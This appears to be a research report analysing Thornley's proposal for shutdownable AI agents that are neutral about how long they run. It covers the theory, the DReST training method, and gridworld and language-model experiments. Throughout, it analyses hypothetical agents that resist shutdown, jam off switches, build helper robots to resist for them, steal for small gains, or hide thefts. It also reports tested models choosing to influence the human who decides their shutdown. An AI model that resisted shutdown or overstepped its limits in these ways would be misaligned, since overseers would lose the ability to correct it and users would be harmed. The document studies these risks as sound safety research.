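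An agent that is neutral about length may still prevent its own shutdown in some cases. For example, the most convenient place to build a paperclip factory might be on top of the only shutdown button. Building there would prevent shutdown without using any resources that the agent could have put to better use. Thornley regards this as accidental resistance, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. He suggests having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by chance.

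Another worry is that a neutral agent might build other agents to help with its work, and those might resist shutdown. Thornley points out that the easiest way to make a new agent is to copy the old one exactly, and the copy would be neutral too. To build a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original would probably have to train it, and would then have the same difficulty controlling it that we have with the agents we train. This makes resistant helpers less likely, but it doesn't give the original agent a reason to object to them.

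A harder case arises when the agent treats the length of its run as evidence. Suppose it thinks that if it resisted and was still running afterwards, it must be powerful and able to make 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2.

| Action | If the run is short | If the run is long | Probability of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | [1] | [1, 2] | 0.1 |
| Resist with many resources | [0] | [0, 10] | 0.9 |
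| Resist with few resources | [0] | [0, 11] | 0.1001 |

Allowing is better in a short run and resisting is better in a long one, so the Neutrality condition doesn't settle the choice between them. Thornley's main reply is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, which is why the last row has an 11. The agent then prefers the feeble attempt to the serious one, and the feeble attempt barely changes the probability of a long run.

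He also expects the effect to be small in practice. If the agent allowed shutdown and nobody shut it down, that would be good news too, because it would suggest that people were willing to let it carry on. As the agent finds out how powerful it is and what people will allow, it learns less about these things from how long it runs, but resisting still has the same drawbacks. These are predictions about what agents would believe, so they are less certain than the proof. If an agent thought that only a determined effort would reveal its power, it might prefer to make a serious attempt to resist shutdown.

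### Putting different lengths on one scale

The Neutrality condition also leaves many ordinary decisions unsettled. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants money for its user can take $1 now or invest it and get $3 at the second timestep. Either way, it has a 0.01 probability of shutting down before the second timestep. Taking the money gives [1] if the agent shuts down early and [1, 0] if it doesn't, while investing gives [0] or [0, 3]. Investing is therefore better unless the agent shuts down early. A useful agent should invest, but the Neutrality condition doesn't imply that it will.

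Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, fills this gap. Each lottery's score is the sum of its expected utilities conditional on each length, without weighting them by how likely the lottery makes each length. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest score. If every dollar counts the same at both lengths, taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

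To add these amounts, we need a common scale. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among runs of the same length satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent them. But this gives a separate utility function for each length, and these functions don't determine whether a dollar in a short run counts for as much as a dollar in a long one. POST doesn't determine this either, because the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths.

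The solution adapts an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two lotteries, each with an equal chance of a short run and a long run:

- Early: [1] or [0, 0]
- Late: [0] or [0, 1]

The option Early gives an extra dollar if the run is short, and Late gives it if the run is long. If the agent is exactly indifferent between them, the extra dollar is worth the same to it at both lengths. Designers can produce this indifference by training the agent to choose randomly between Early and Late, and then training it always to take an improved version of either one, to make sure the tie is exact. An agent that still chose randomly when Early paid $2 would have a preference gap, and its choices would not settle how the value of a dollar in a short run compares with its value in a long one.

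Thornley proves that it doesn't matter which pair of lotteries the designers use for this comparison. He assumes transitivity and a weak version of the Independence axiom. Under the usual version, mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes which one the agent prefers. The weak version applies only when the agent is exactly indifferent between the two lotteries and both give the same probability to each length.

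Designers can value a dollar differently in short and long runs. If they make an extra dollar in a short run worth only as much as an extra 50 cents in a long run, the agent behaves as if short runs were half as likely as long ones. This lets them decide how far ahead the agent plans. If short runs have a weight of 0.75 and long runs 0.25, taking the money scores 1 and investing scores 0.75, so the agent takes the money. The weights act as fixed odds that stay the same whatever the agent does. By contrast, Thornley says that Armstrong's indifferent agents act as if nobody will ever shut them down, so they would make long-term investments even if shutdown was almost certain to come first.

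The derivation of Neutrality+ is easiest to follow with the investing example. We can write each lottery as a pair of utilities, the first for a short run and the second for a long run. Investing is (0, 3) and taking the money is (1, 1).

1. Construct a lottery with an equal chance of each length and utilities (0, 2.5). By the Neutrality condition, the agent prefers investing, which is as good in a short run and better in a long one.
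2. Move 1.25 units of utility from the long run to the short run, which gives (1.25, 1.25). Since the utilities are on a common scale and the two lengths are equally likely, the agent is indifferent between this lottery and the last one.
3. By the Neutrality condition again, the agent prefers (1.25, 1.25) to taking the money, because it is better at both lengths.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the money.

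The same method works for any two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, if one has a higher sum. With more than two lengths, the agent may need several moves like the one in the second step, and the weak version of Independence ensures that it is indifferent to each. The real probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 disappear in the first step because the Neutrality condition doesn't depend on them.

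An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like someone who is certain that nothing she does can affect when she will die. She might still save money and make plans, but she wouldn't wear a seat belt if its only benefit were that it could save her life. The agent doesn't have to believe anything false, since it may know that it can change the odds of early shutdown. The comparison also suggests that the agent might be reckless, and Thornley accepts that such an agent would steal for a small gain even if this made early shutdown almost certain.

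An agent with these preference gaps would still avoid accidents, because a trajectory's length depends on when the agent receives the shutdown signal, not on when it stops being able to work. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot will shut down at the fifth timestep whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of the first four timesteps and a 50% chance of being hit and earning nothing, so its expected total is 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses the first timestep and earns 3. Both choices lead to trajectories of the same length, so the robot prefers the higher total and waits.

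Neutrality+ does conflict with the full Independence axiom. Thornley shows this with three lotteries:

- X: [1] with probability 0.8, [1, 5] with probability 0.2
- Y: [1] with probability 0.2, [0, 5] with probability 0.8
- Z: [1, 0] for certain

The agent prefers X to Y because X is as good as Y in a short run and has a total of 6 instead of 5 in a long one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets Z instead. Short runs are worth 1 in both mixtures. But in the mixture of X and Z, most of the long runs come from Z and are worth only 1, so the average long run is worth about 1.83. In the mixture of Y and Z, the average is about 2.78. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, although it prefers X to Y.

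The agent's preferences over same-length lotteries are nevertheless complete. Each of these lotteries has a sum, so for any two of them, either one sum is higher or the sums are equal. If competent agents only choose between same-length lotteries, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ never faces a preference gap once deployed. Designers use the gaps in training, where they offer the agent trajectories of different lengths, to produce an agent that ignores how likely each length is when deployed.

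These complete preferences don't bring back the knife edge. Suppose the second timestep in the paperclip example is worth 200 paperclips instead of 2. The expected totals are now 21 for allowing shutdown and 180 for resisting, so an agent that maximizes its expected total has far more reason to resist than before. Under Neutrality+, with every paperclip counting the same at both lengths, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 201 = 202 and resisting scores 0 + 200 = 200. Allowing shutdown was also ahead by 2 when the second timestep was worth 2 paperclips, because resisting loses one paperclip at each length however much the longer run is worth.

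## Whether neutrality about operating time is greedy

Broome's argument that there can be at most one neutral level does not apply to a POST agent, because the agent has preference gaps. But his argument about greediness already allows for gaps. If adding timesteps works like adding people, running longer could cancel a loss of reward that the agent would otherwise care about.

### Losing reward at a timestep that happens anyway

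Broome writes about people, and Thornley doesn't apply the greediness argument to timesteps, so the derivation here is this report's own. It follows Broome's steps, with rewards in place of wellbeing. Suppose an agent compares trajectories of the same length by their total reward, and has no preference about adding a second timestep with any reward from 1 to 6.

| Trajectory | First timestep | Second timestep | Total |
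|---|---|---|---|
| [5] | 5 | does not happen | 5 |
| [5, 1] | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| [3, 6] | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| [3] | 3 | does not happen | 3 |

1. The agent prefers [3, 6] to [5, 1], because they have the same length and [3, 6] has the higher total.
2. Suppose that it also preferred [5] to [3, 6]. By transitivity, it would prefer [5] to [5, 1].
3. But [5, 1] is just [5] with a neutral timestep added, so the agent doesn't prefer [5] to it.
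4. So the agent doesn't prefer [5] to [3, 6].

The first timestep happens in both trajectories, but its reward is 3 instead of 5 in the longer one. The agent prefers [5] to [3], so it would object to that loss by itself, but it doesn't object when the loss comes with an extra timestep.

The agent doesn't prefer [3, 6] to [5] either. It prefers [5] to [3], so it would then have to prefer [3, 6] to [3], and those differ only by a neutral timestep. It also can't value [5] and [3, 6] equally, because it prefers [3, 6] to [5, 1] and would then have to prefer [5] to [5, 1]. The agent therefore has a preference gap between [5] and [3, 6]. An extra timestep can cancel a gain in the same way. The agent doesn't prefer [7, 1] to [5], even though the first timestep is better, because it prefers [5, 6] to [7, 1] and would then have to prefer [5, 6] to [5].

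As with adding people, the width of the neutral range limits how large a loss one addition can cancel. One extra timestep at 6 cancels any loss smaller than 5, and ten cancel any loss smaller than 50.

Under POST, there is no such limit. A POST agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, so it doesn't prefer [5] to [0, 0] or [5, 1000] to [5]. Its neutrality is as greedy as it could be by Broome's test.

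Broome objects that a bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to a bad thing. This objection is about goodness, so it doesn't count against an agent that merely chooses [5] on some occasions and [0, 0] on others. The agent's user might well be annoyed, but the agent's preferences are consistent.

Broome's complaint that greedy neutrality can't do what we need it to do is harder to dismiss. Designers need neutrality to stop an agent from giving things up in order to run longer. But a POST agent that must choose between [5] and [4, 4], and is certain of getting whichever it chooses, will sometimes choose [4, 4], giving up a unit of reward at the first timestep and running for longer.

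Having more options can keep an agent from wasting timesteps. An agent that can choose among [5], [0, 0] and [5, 0] never picks [0, 0], because it prefers [5, 0]. It wastes the first timestep only if every way of running longer involves some waste, which is unfortunately often true when running longer requires resisting shutdown.

### When every length remains possible

The loss counts again once the agent is uncertain how long it will run. Consider two lotteries that come close to [5] and [3, 6]:

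| Option | If the run is short | If the run is long | Probability of a long run | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | [5] | [5, 6] | 0.01 | 5.06 |
| Sacrifice | [3] | [3, 6] | 0.99 | 8.94 |

Both lengths are possible whichever option the agent chooses, so the Neutrality condition applies and the agent compares the options at each length. Keep gives 5 rather than 3 in a short run and 11 rather than 9 in a long one. The agent always chooses Keep, although it has no preference between [5] and [3, 6] themselves.

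Sacrifice has the higher expected total, by 3.88. It loses 2 at the first timestep, but it raises the probability of the second timestep by 0.98, which adds 5.88 because the reward there is 6. The agent counts the loss of 2 but ignores the gain of 5.88, because it leaves out anything it would gain or lose just by making one length more likely than another. The longer run therefore no longer absorbs the loss.

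The policy assessors in Broome's argument contradicted themselves by leaving out the people a policy adds in much the same way. To see why the agent avoids their contradiction, add a third option, Coast, which gives [5] with probability 0.01 and [5, 1] with probability 0.99. Under Neutrality+, with rewards on the same scale at both lengths, the scores are

- Keep: 5 + 11 = 16
- Sacrifice: 3 + 9 = 12
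- Coast: 5 + 6 = 11

The agent prefers Keep to Sacrifice, Sacrifice to Coast, and Keep to Coast. The last preference corresponds to the assessors' unwanted conclusion that world A is better than world B, which only adds a neutral life. Here the preference is harmless because the agent has an ordinary reason for it. If the run is long, Keep earns 6 at the second timestep and Coast earns only 1.

Suppose instead that Keep would also earn only 1 at the second timestep. It would then tie with Coast at 11 and rank below Sacrifice. The agent would choose Sacrifice, giving up 2 at the first timestep to gain 5 at the second, which is the kind of investment a useful agent should make. Broome's contradiction requires an option in which the extra timestep definitely doesn't happen, and no such option exists if every length is always possible.

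In principle, the economists could do something similar. A planner could have no preference between populations of different sizes and accept no loss merely to make one size more likely. She could then compare policies separately at each possible size, and conclude that climate change is bad if people would be worse off at every size. But she would also refuse any sacrifice whose only effect was to make human extinction less likely. And although designers can train an agent to have such preferences, the planner would need some reason to think that her preferences match how good the policies are.

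### An agent that steals

The gains and losses that a neutral agent ignores can be very large. In Thornley's Work or Steal example, designers have trained an agent to be neutral about how long it runs and otherwise to want as much money as possible in its user's account. It can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the second timestep, it earns another $100 whether it worked or stole, but people will probably shut it down if it steals.

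| Option | Balance if the run is short | Balance if the run is long | Probability of a long run | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.99 | $100.00 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.01 | $3.00 |

The agent always steals, because stealing leaves the user $1 better off at each length. But stealing lowers the expected balance by $97, because it adds $1 and loses $98 by making the second timestep less likely. The agent would still steal if the later earnings were $1 million instead of $100, even though stealing would then lower the expected balance by $979,999.

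Whether the agent works honestly or jams an off switch, it gives up a little at the first timestep and becomes much more likely to reach the second. We approve of staying in operation by behaving well and disapprove of doing so by disabling the switch, but a neutral agent won't give up anything for either. People therefore can't deter it by threatening to shut it down. Designers also can't prevent the theft by making the agent care a little about running longer, because it would then have some reason to jam the switch. They have to change its preferences among outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

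Thorstad's comparison with a tax dodger fits this agent well. Thornley can again reply that the agent isn't overlooking anything it cares about, since it has no preference between [1, 100] and [2]. But its user would much rather have $101 than $2, and the agent's purpose is to increase the user's balance. Thornley agrees that this is a downside. Thorstad calls this lost performance a "safety tax", and thinks we should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before deciding to accept it.

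One of Thornley's three points in defence of neutrality is that any scheme will sometimes lead agents to do things we don't like, unless it makes them always do what we want. This is right, but schemes may differ in how often that happens and how much damage it does. In Work or Steal, the designers succeeded in making the agent want a high balance, and an agent that maximized the expected balance would have worked, so the theft is a result of neutrality itself. It is at least predictable, since designers know which consideration the agent will leave out.

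He also points out that the agent lets people shut it down after the theft, which is much better than an agent that misbehaves and can't be stopped. Neutrality should also make the theft easier to notice, because hiding it would take some effort and a neutral agent won't make that effort merely to reduce the chance of early shutdown. But shutting the agent down doesn't undo what it has already done, and the agent would be just as willing to do something irreversible for an extra dollar. It might also hide a theft if people who discovered thefts took the money back and left the agent running, because a secret theft would then leave the user richer than an open one in a run of the same length. The defence is therefore strongest when people respond to misconduct by shutting the agent down at once.

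Thornley also points out that people can retrain the agent after shutting it down. Suppose they train it to dislike illegal actions, so that stealing is worth 0 to it at the first timestep instead of 2. Working then beats stealing by 1 to 0 in a short run and by 101 to 100 in a long one, so the agent works. This fixes the example, but if the dislike subtracts only 2 from the value of any theft, the agent will still steal $4 rather than earn $1. Designers could make the dislike stronger, but they have to build into the agent's goal a dislike of everything that concern for its future work would otherwise have discouraged.

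Many researchers worry that designers will have to get a powerful agent's goals right on the first try, because a misaligned agent won't let them try again. Thornley argues that with his proposal they only have to get POST right the first time, and can then correct the rest by repeated retraining. This would be a major advantage, provided that the harm before each correction isn't catastrophic and that retraining doesn't damage the agent's neutrality. The advantage also depends on people shutting the agent down before they retrain it. If they tried to change its goal while it was running, it could expect to do worse by its present goal in a run of the same length, so neutrality would give it no reason to let them.

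### Accidents and other damage

An agent that cares so little about being shut down can still take care not to wreck itself. Thornley's rubbish-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic, because a car that hit it would ruin its run without changing the run's length. He counts never receiving the shutdown signal as one more possible length, so the robot would be just as careful if it knew the signal would never come.

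This suggests a way to deter the agent from stealing. Suppose that people respond to theft by blocking the agent's access to money but leave it running until the end of the second timestep, when they shut it down whatever it has done. Stealing then gives [2, 0] with probability 0.99 and [2, 100] with probability 0.01, while working gives [1, 100] with certainty. All these trajectories have the same length, so the agent compares an expected $3 with $101 and works. The threat of losing access to money deters the agent, whereas the threat of shutdown did not, although the user loses the same $100 in either case.

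The robot's caution also depends on what people do after an accident. In Thornley's version, the robot shuts down at the fifth timestep whatever happens. Suppose instead that people switch off any robot hit by a car, ending its run after one timestep, and that a robot that waits has a 1% chance of early shutdown for an unrelated reason.

| Option | If the run is short | If the run is long | Probability of a long run | Expected total |
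|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | [0] | [1, 1, 1, 1] | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wait | [0] | [0, 1, 1, 1] | 0.99 | 2.97 |

Now the Neutrality condition implies that the robot crosses. The options are equally good in a short run, and crossing is better in a long one, by 4 to 3. Every accident leads to a short run, so the long runs include only the crossings that went well. Designers could restore the robot's caution by leaving damaged robots on until the usual shutdown time. But people naturally switch off broken machines, and this practice would make a neutral robot reckless.

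So ignoring changes in length isn't always as harmless for an agent as it was in the choice between Keep and Sacrifice. The agent cares about the average outcome at each length, and its actions change those averages if they affect which outcomes occur in short runs and which in long ones. Thornley discusses agents that do this deliberately, which he calls "managing the news". Suppose an agent earns $1 at each of its first two timesteps, and then a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent runs for a third timestep but earns nothing then. If it lands tails, people will probably shut the agent down before the third timestep, but it would earn $3 then if they didn't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the coin lands tails.

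| Option | Probability of [1, 1, 0] | Probability of [1, 1] | Probability of [1, 1, 3] | Average total over three timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.50 |
| Build | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.33 |

The robot doesn't change any of the rewards. A two-timestep run is worth $2 with or without it, but three-timestep runs are better on average with it because more of them are profitable. If building the robot is free, a neutral agent will build it, and the robot will resist shutdown.

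Thornley doesn't expect this to be a serious problem in practice. The agent has to commit itself to resisting before it hears the news, since afterwards it would no longer choose to give anything up to resist. Committing itself will take resources. If building the robot costs $1 at the first timestep, building it scores 3.33 under Neutrality+ and not building it scores 4.50. He also expects that the cheapest way to build the robot would be to do it openly, so people could notice and shut the agent down.

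These points reduce the problem only if the robot is expensive enough. By the same calculation, the agent would still build it for less than about 42 cents. In the simpler cases of resistance, any loss was enough to stop a neutral agent, as long as resisting had no advantage at any length of operating time.

### The break at certainty

All these results require every option to have some chance of each length. In Work or Steal, let p be the probability that stealing leads to early shutdown, and keep the probabilities for working unchanged. The expected balance from stealing is then 2 + 100(1 − p) dollars, compared with $100 from working.

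| p | Expected balance from stealing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $102.00 | sometimes steals |
| 0.01 | $101.00 | always steals |
| 0.99 | $3.00 | always steals |
| 0.999999 | $2.0001 | always steals |
| 1 | $2.00 | sometimes steals |

When p is 1, stealing gives [2] for certain, but working could still lead to a run of either length. The two lotteries share only one length, so the agent has no preference between them. The same is true when p is 0, because stealing then always leads to a long run. The agent has the same preference at every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

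An agent that maximized the expected balance would give less weight to a long run after stealing as that run became less likely. A neutral agent gives the run the same weight whether its probability is one half or one in a million, and excludes it from the comparison only when the probability is zero.

The agent's choices can therefore depend on guesses about very unlikely events. Suppose it thinks that if it stole and was still running afterwards, it would earn $90 at the second timestep instead of $100. Under Neutrality+, stealing scores 2 + 92 = 94 and working scores 102, so the agent works. It steals if it expects to earn more than $98 in that situation and works if it expects less. The same threshold applies even if its chance of still running after a theft is one in a million, and it would probably have little evidence about such a case.

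Thornley's argument that competent agents never give any length a probability of zero assumes that they learn by conditioning on their evidence. He cites standard arguments that agents should learn this way, since other methods can lead them to accept sets of bets that guarantee a loss, or make their beliefs less accurate. An agent can give every length some probability. For example, it could give 1/4 to a run of one timestep, 1/8 to two timesteps and so on, and the remaining 1/2 to never receiving the shutdown signal.

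But an agent could be good enough to deploy without having ideal beliefs. Training corrects mistakes that affect an agent's performance, and treating a one in a billion chance as zero would almost never lower it. People often treat remote possibilities as ruled out and reconsider if something surprising happens. Reconsidering in this way isn't conditioning, but it doesn't make them incompetent. So the argument gives designers a good reason to discourage certainty about length, but it doesn't show that capable agents will avoid it on their own.

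Designers also need an agent's training to carry across the break. Cullen and colleagues hope that agents trained to choose randomly between lengths will be neutral in deployment, where they are uncertain when they will be shut down.

Rounding small probabilities to zero isn't dangerous when the agent is sure that its run will be short whatever it does, because all its options then have the same length and it compares them in the ordinary way. It is dangerous when the agent is sure that resisting shutdown would work but thinks that people might otherwise shut it down early. Powerful agents are the most likely to be in that position.

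## What trained length-neutral agents do, and the performance they give up

Thornley and several co-authors have begun training agents to satisfy POST, first in very small simulated worlds and then with language models. Most of the agents move around a gridworld, a board of a few squares, and collect coins of different values. A run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a shutdown-delay button, which adds moves. The agent therefore chooses between a short run and a long one, and is certain to get the one it chooses.

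### A reward that shrinks with repetition

An ordinary reward for collecting coins teaches an agent to press the button whenever a long run gives it access to better coins. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* introduces a different reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and a coin earns it less if it has already chosen the same trajectory-length often. In round i, a coin of value c earns

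λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the present length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at the present length.

The exponent measures how many more times the agent has chosen the current length than the (i − 1)/k times it would have if it had divided its earlier rounds evenly. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh, another long run earns 0.59 times the usual reward and a short run earns 1.69 times. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding, however different their coins are, while better coins still earn more within each length.

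This works only if the agent cannot observe its earlier choices. Over two rounds, an agent that always collects the best coins for its chosen length would earn

- 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 if it chooses the same length twice
- 2.00 on average if it tosses a coin each time
- 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 if it chooses a different length the second time.

An agent that remembered the first round would do best by switching lengths. It would then choose a definite length in every round, which counts as a preference on Thornley's behavioural definition. The researchers therefore make every round look the same. The agent observes only its own position and whether each coin and the button are still there, so it can't alternate between lengths. This is easy to arrange in a gridworld but may be harder with agents that keep notes from one task to the next.

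The paper states a theorem that, in any series of more than one round, the agent earns the most by splitting evenly between lengths and collecting the best coins at each. This seems wrong for long series. With the paper's settings of 64 rounds and λ = 0.9, the formula gives about 1% more expected reward to an agent that chooses one of two lengths 30% of the time than to one that splits evenly, because the agent earns a very large bonus for choosing a length it has neglected for many rounds. With 32 rounds, an even split is better. This matters little in practice, since the trained agents split almost evenly anyway.

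### Two measures and the first results

The researchers score agents in two ways. The Neutrality score, which is separate from the Neutrality condition, is the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses:

Neutrality score = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

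Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

In the main example, the run lasts four moves, the button adds four more, and the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that splits evenly but takes the coin worth 2 in both cases has a Usefulness of 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. (The researchers also discount coins slightly if the agent collects them later.)

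The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds. Standard methods that learn the value of each action can't learn to choose at random, so they used one that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3, with average scores of 0.20 for Neutrality and 0.94 for Usefulness. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness.

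Designers using DReST on a harder task would need to know m, the best possible result at each length, and they usually won't. The researchers therefore trained agents without dividing by m, in a gridworld where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 means choosing the less common length about 11% of the time, so a rough estimate of m may be enough to keep an agent choosing at random.

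### Gridworlds the agents had not seen

These first agents each learned a single gridworld, so they could have memorized a route. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on others. They used two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Agents | Usefulness, training gridworlds | Usefulness, new gridworlds | Neutrality score, new gridworlds |
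|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The random choice between lengths carried over only partly to new gridworlds. An average score of 0.75 could come from an agent that chose one length about 79% of the time in every gridworld, or from one that split evenly in three quarters of the gridworlds and always chose the same length in the rest. The second case would be more worrying, because the agent would have definite preferences about length in a quarter of the gridworlds.

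Training on more varied gridworlds made agents much more neutral in new ones. The 976 training gridworlds were rotated, reflected and shifted versions of only 34 originals. When Cullen and colleagues trained PPO agents for a fifth of the usual time, the Neutrality score in new gridworlds was 0.52 for agents trained on the 34 originals alone and 0.81 for agents trained on all 976. So agents don't learn neutrality as a general rule from a few examples, at least at this scale.

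The DReST agents also had higher Usefulness in new gridworlds, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training gridworlds too closely. Another possibility is that short runs are easier to play well. An agent that presses the button has to reach it and then find the best coin. A DReST agent often skips the button, and its Usefulness then depends only on the coins it can reach in a short run. Scoring short and long runs separately would help decide between these explanations.

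A high Neutrality score in one gridworld also doesn't show that an agent has a preference gap, since the agent might value the two runs exactly equally. To show a gap, the same agent has to choose at random between a short run and each of two long runs, and always choose the better long run over the worse one. The first experiments found the parts of this pattern in separate agents. Cullen and colleagues came closer with a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 1,000 questions about gridworlds with different coin values. It chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never chose a worse run of either length. Exact ties can't explain this, because at most one value of the long run's coin could produce a tie with any given short run.

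### Language models that can alter their shutdown

The gridworld agents choose between guaranteed run lengths, but the case for shutdownable agents depends on how such agents choose between lotteries. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 100 questions in which Llama-3.2-3B could influence the human who would decide when to shut it down. In their example, leaving the human alone gives a 0.9 probability of a short run with 21 coins and a 0.1 probability of a long run with 46, for an average of 23.5. Influencing the human gives a 0.25 probability of a short run with 8 coins and a 0.75 probability of a long run with 30, for an average of 24.5. The Neutrality condition requires the model to leave the human alone, since that gives more coins at either length.

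A version of the model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the human 91% of the time, and the DReST version did so 47% of the time. But 47% is about what we would expect if the training had taught the model to answer at random. The question also included the statement that influencing the human had the higher expected value, which may have encouraged both versions to choose it.

A revised version of the study, from June 2026, has a better test. Cullen and colleagues used DReST to train two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions about everyday tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a good and a bad result in a short run and a good and a bad result in a long one. The researchers then asked 500 questions about altering the odds of early shutdown, which the training had not covered. In one of them, the model is drafting a speech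 for a mayor:

| Option | Score if the run is short | Score if the run is long | Probability of a long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 | 9 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Alter the odds | 3 | 8 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

In every question, altering the odds raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer.

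| Model | Neutrality score | Average probability of altering the odds | Questions where altering was the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.009 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.709 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

The Neutrality score here comes from a separate set of questions where the lengths were certain. After training, both models answered those questions almost perfectly, with a Usefulness of 1.000.

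Random answering can't explain these results, because Llama began below one half and moved further away from it, while Qwen began above one half and ended well below. This is the best evidence so far for Thornley's prediction that training on certain lengths will make agents neutral between lotteries. But the Neutrality condition rules out altering the odds in any of these questions, and the models still gave that answer a probability of 0.23 to 0.30. A system that always gave its most likely answer would almost never alter the odds, but one that sampled its answers according to their probabilities, as language models often do, would alter them in more than a fifth of cases.

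Three further sets of questions help to show what the models had learned. When altering the odds improved the score at each length, Qwen favoured it, as the Neutrality condition requires. When it made no difference to the score at either length, Qwen was close to indifferent. When it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length, Qwen was only weakly against it, although an agent that maximized its expected score would also refuse. Llama was reluctant to alter the odds even when this improved the score at each length. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone rather than to be neutral about it. That would be safer in some ways, but it differs from the disposition in Thornley's argument and might fail under different pressures.

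The tests also used multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the models didn't have to notice that they could influence a shutdown, work out how to do it, or act over many steps. Both models are far smaller than the strongest current systems. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents that operate computers and browse websites. They will also test whether POST carries over to unfamiliar situations better than other safety training does, which it must do to protect people when that other training fails.

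### What Usefulness leaves out

The experiments seem to show that neutrality is cheap, since the DReST agents were about as useful as the ordinary ones, or more so. But Usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose. Suppose the best short run yields S coins, the best long run yields L, and the agent chooses the long run with probability p. If it always collects the best coins for its chosen length, then

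- Usefulness = p × L/L + (1 − p) × S/S = 1
- expected coins = pL + (1 − p)S.

Usefulness is 1 whatever p, S and L are, so an agent that always stopped early would still get a perfect score. In the first gridworld, a perfect DReST agent would collect 2.5 coins on average, and a perfect ordinary agent 3. Cullen and colleagues say that expected coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use that measure because an agent could do well on it only by preferring long runs, which would violate POST.

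Thorstad argues that the loss can be as large as we like. In his example, a run lasts two moves and the button adds three more. An agent that presses the button can collect both coins on the board, and one that doesn't can collect only one. A neutral agent presses it half the time. If we put more coins within reach of the long run, the agent still presses it half the time:

| Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Usefulness | Average for a neutral agent | Average loss from not always pressing |
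|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 | 499.5 |

DReST has this effect because it divides by m. The agent earns as much reward for one coin in a short run as for a thousand in a long one, so it gains nothing by favouring the long run. The number of lost coins has no upper limit, but with two lengths and an even split, the agent never loses more than half of what it could have had. With more lengths, it can lose a larger share. An agent that chose evenly among ten lengths would lose nearly 90% if almost all the value lay in the longest.

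Both papers also discuss a tax, which is the extra training that agents need before they collect coins well. That tax was small in the gridworlds, where DReST agents learned about as quickly as ordinary agents. Thorstad's safety tax is instead the work that a fully trained agent fails to do, which neither paper measures.

Thornley answers that the coin toss is a feature of training, since he expects deployed agents to face lotteries in which every length is possible. If people decide how long such an agent runs, it does as well as it can in the time it has, and the loss Thorstad describes doesn't occur.

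But the loss returns when the agent can affect how long it runs. In Thornley's Work or Steal example, the agent wouldn't give up an extra $1 to make a long run likely, and its loss from refusing also grows without limit as later earnings rise. The speech-writing test counts the same kind of refusal as a success, even though leaving the odds alone lowers the expected score from 6.5 to 6.0. If the agent could alter the odds without giving anything up, it would be indifferent and might choose at random, much as it does in the gridworld.

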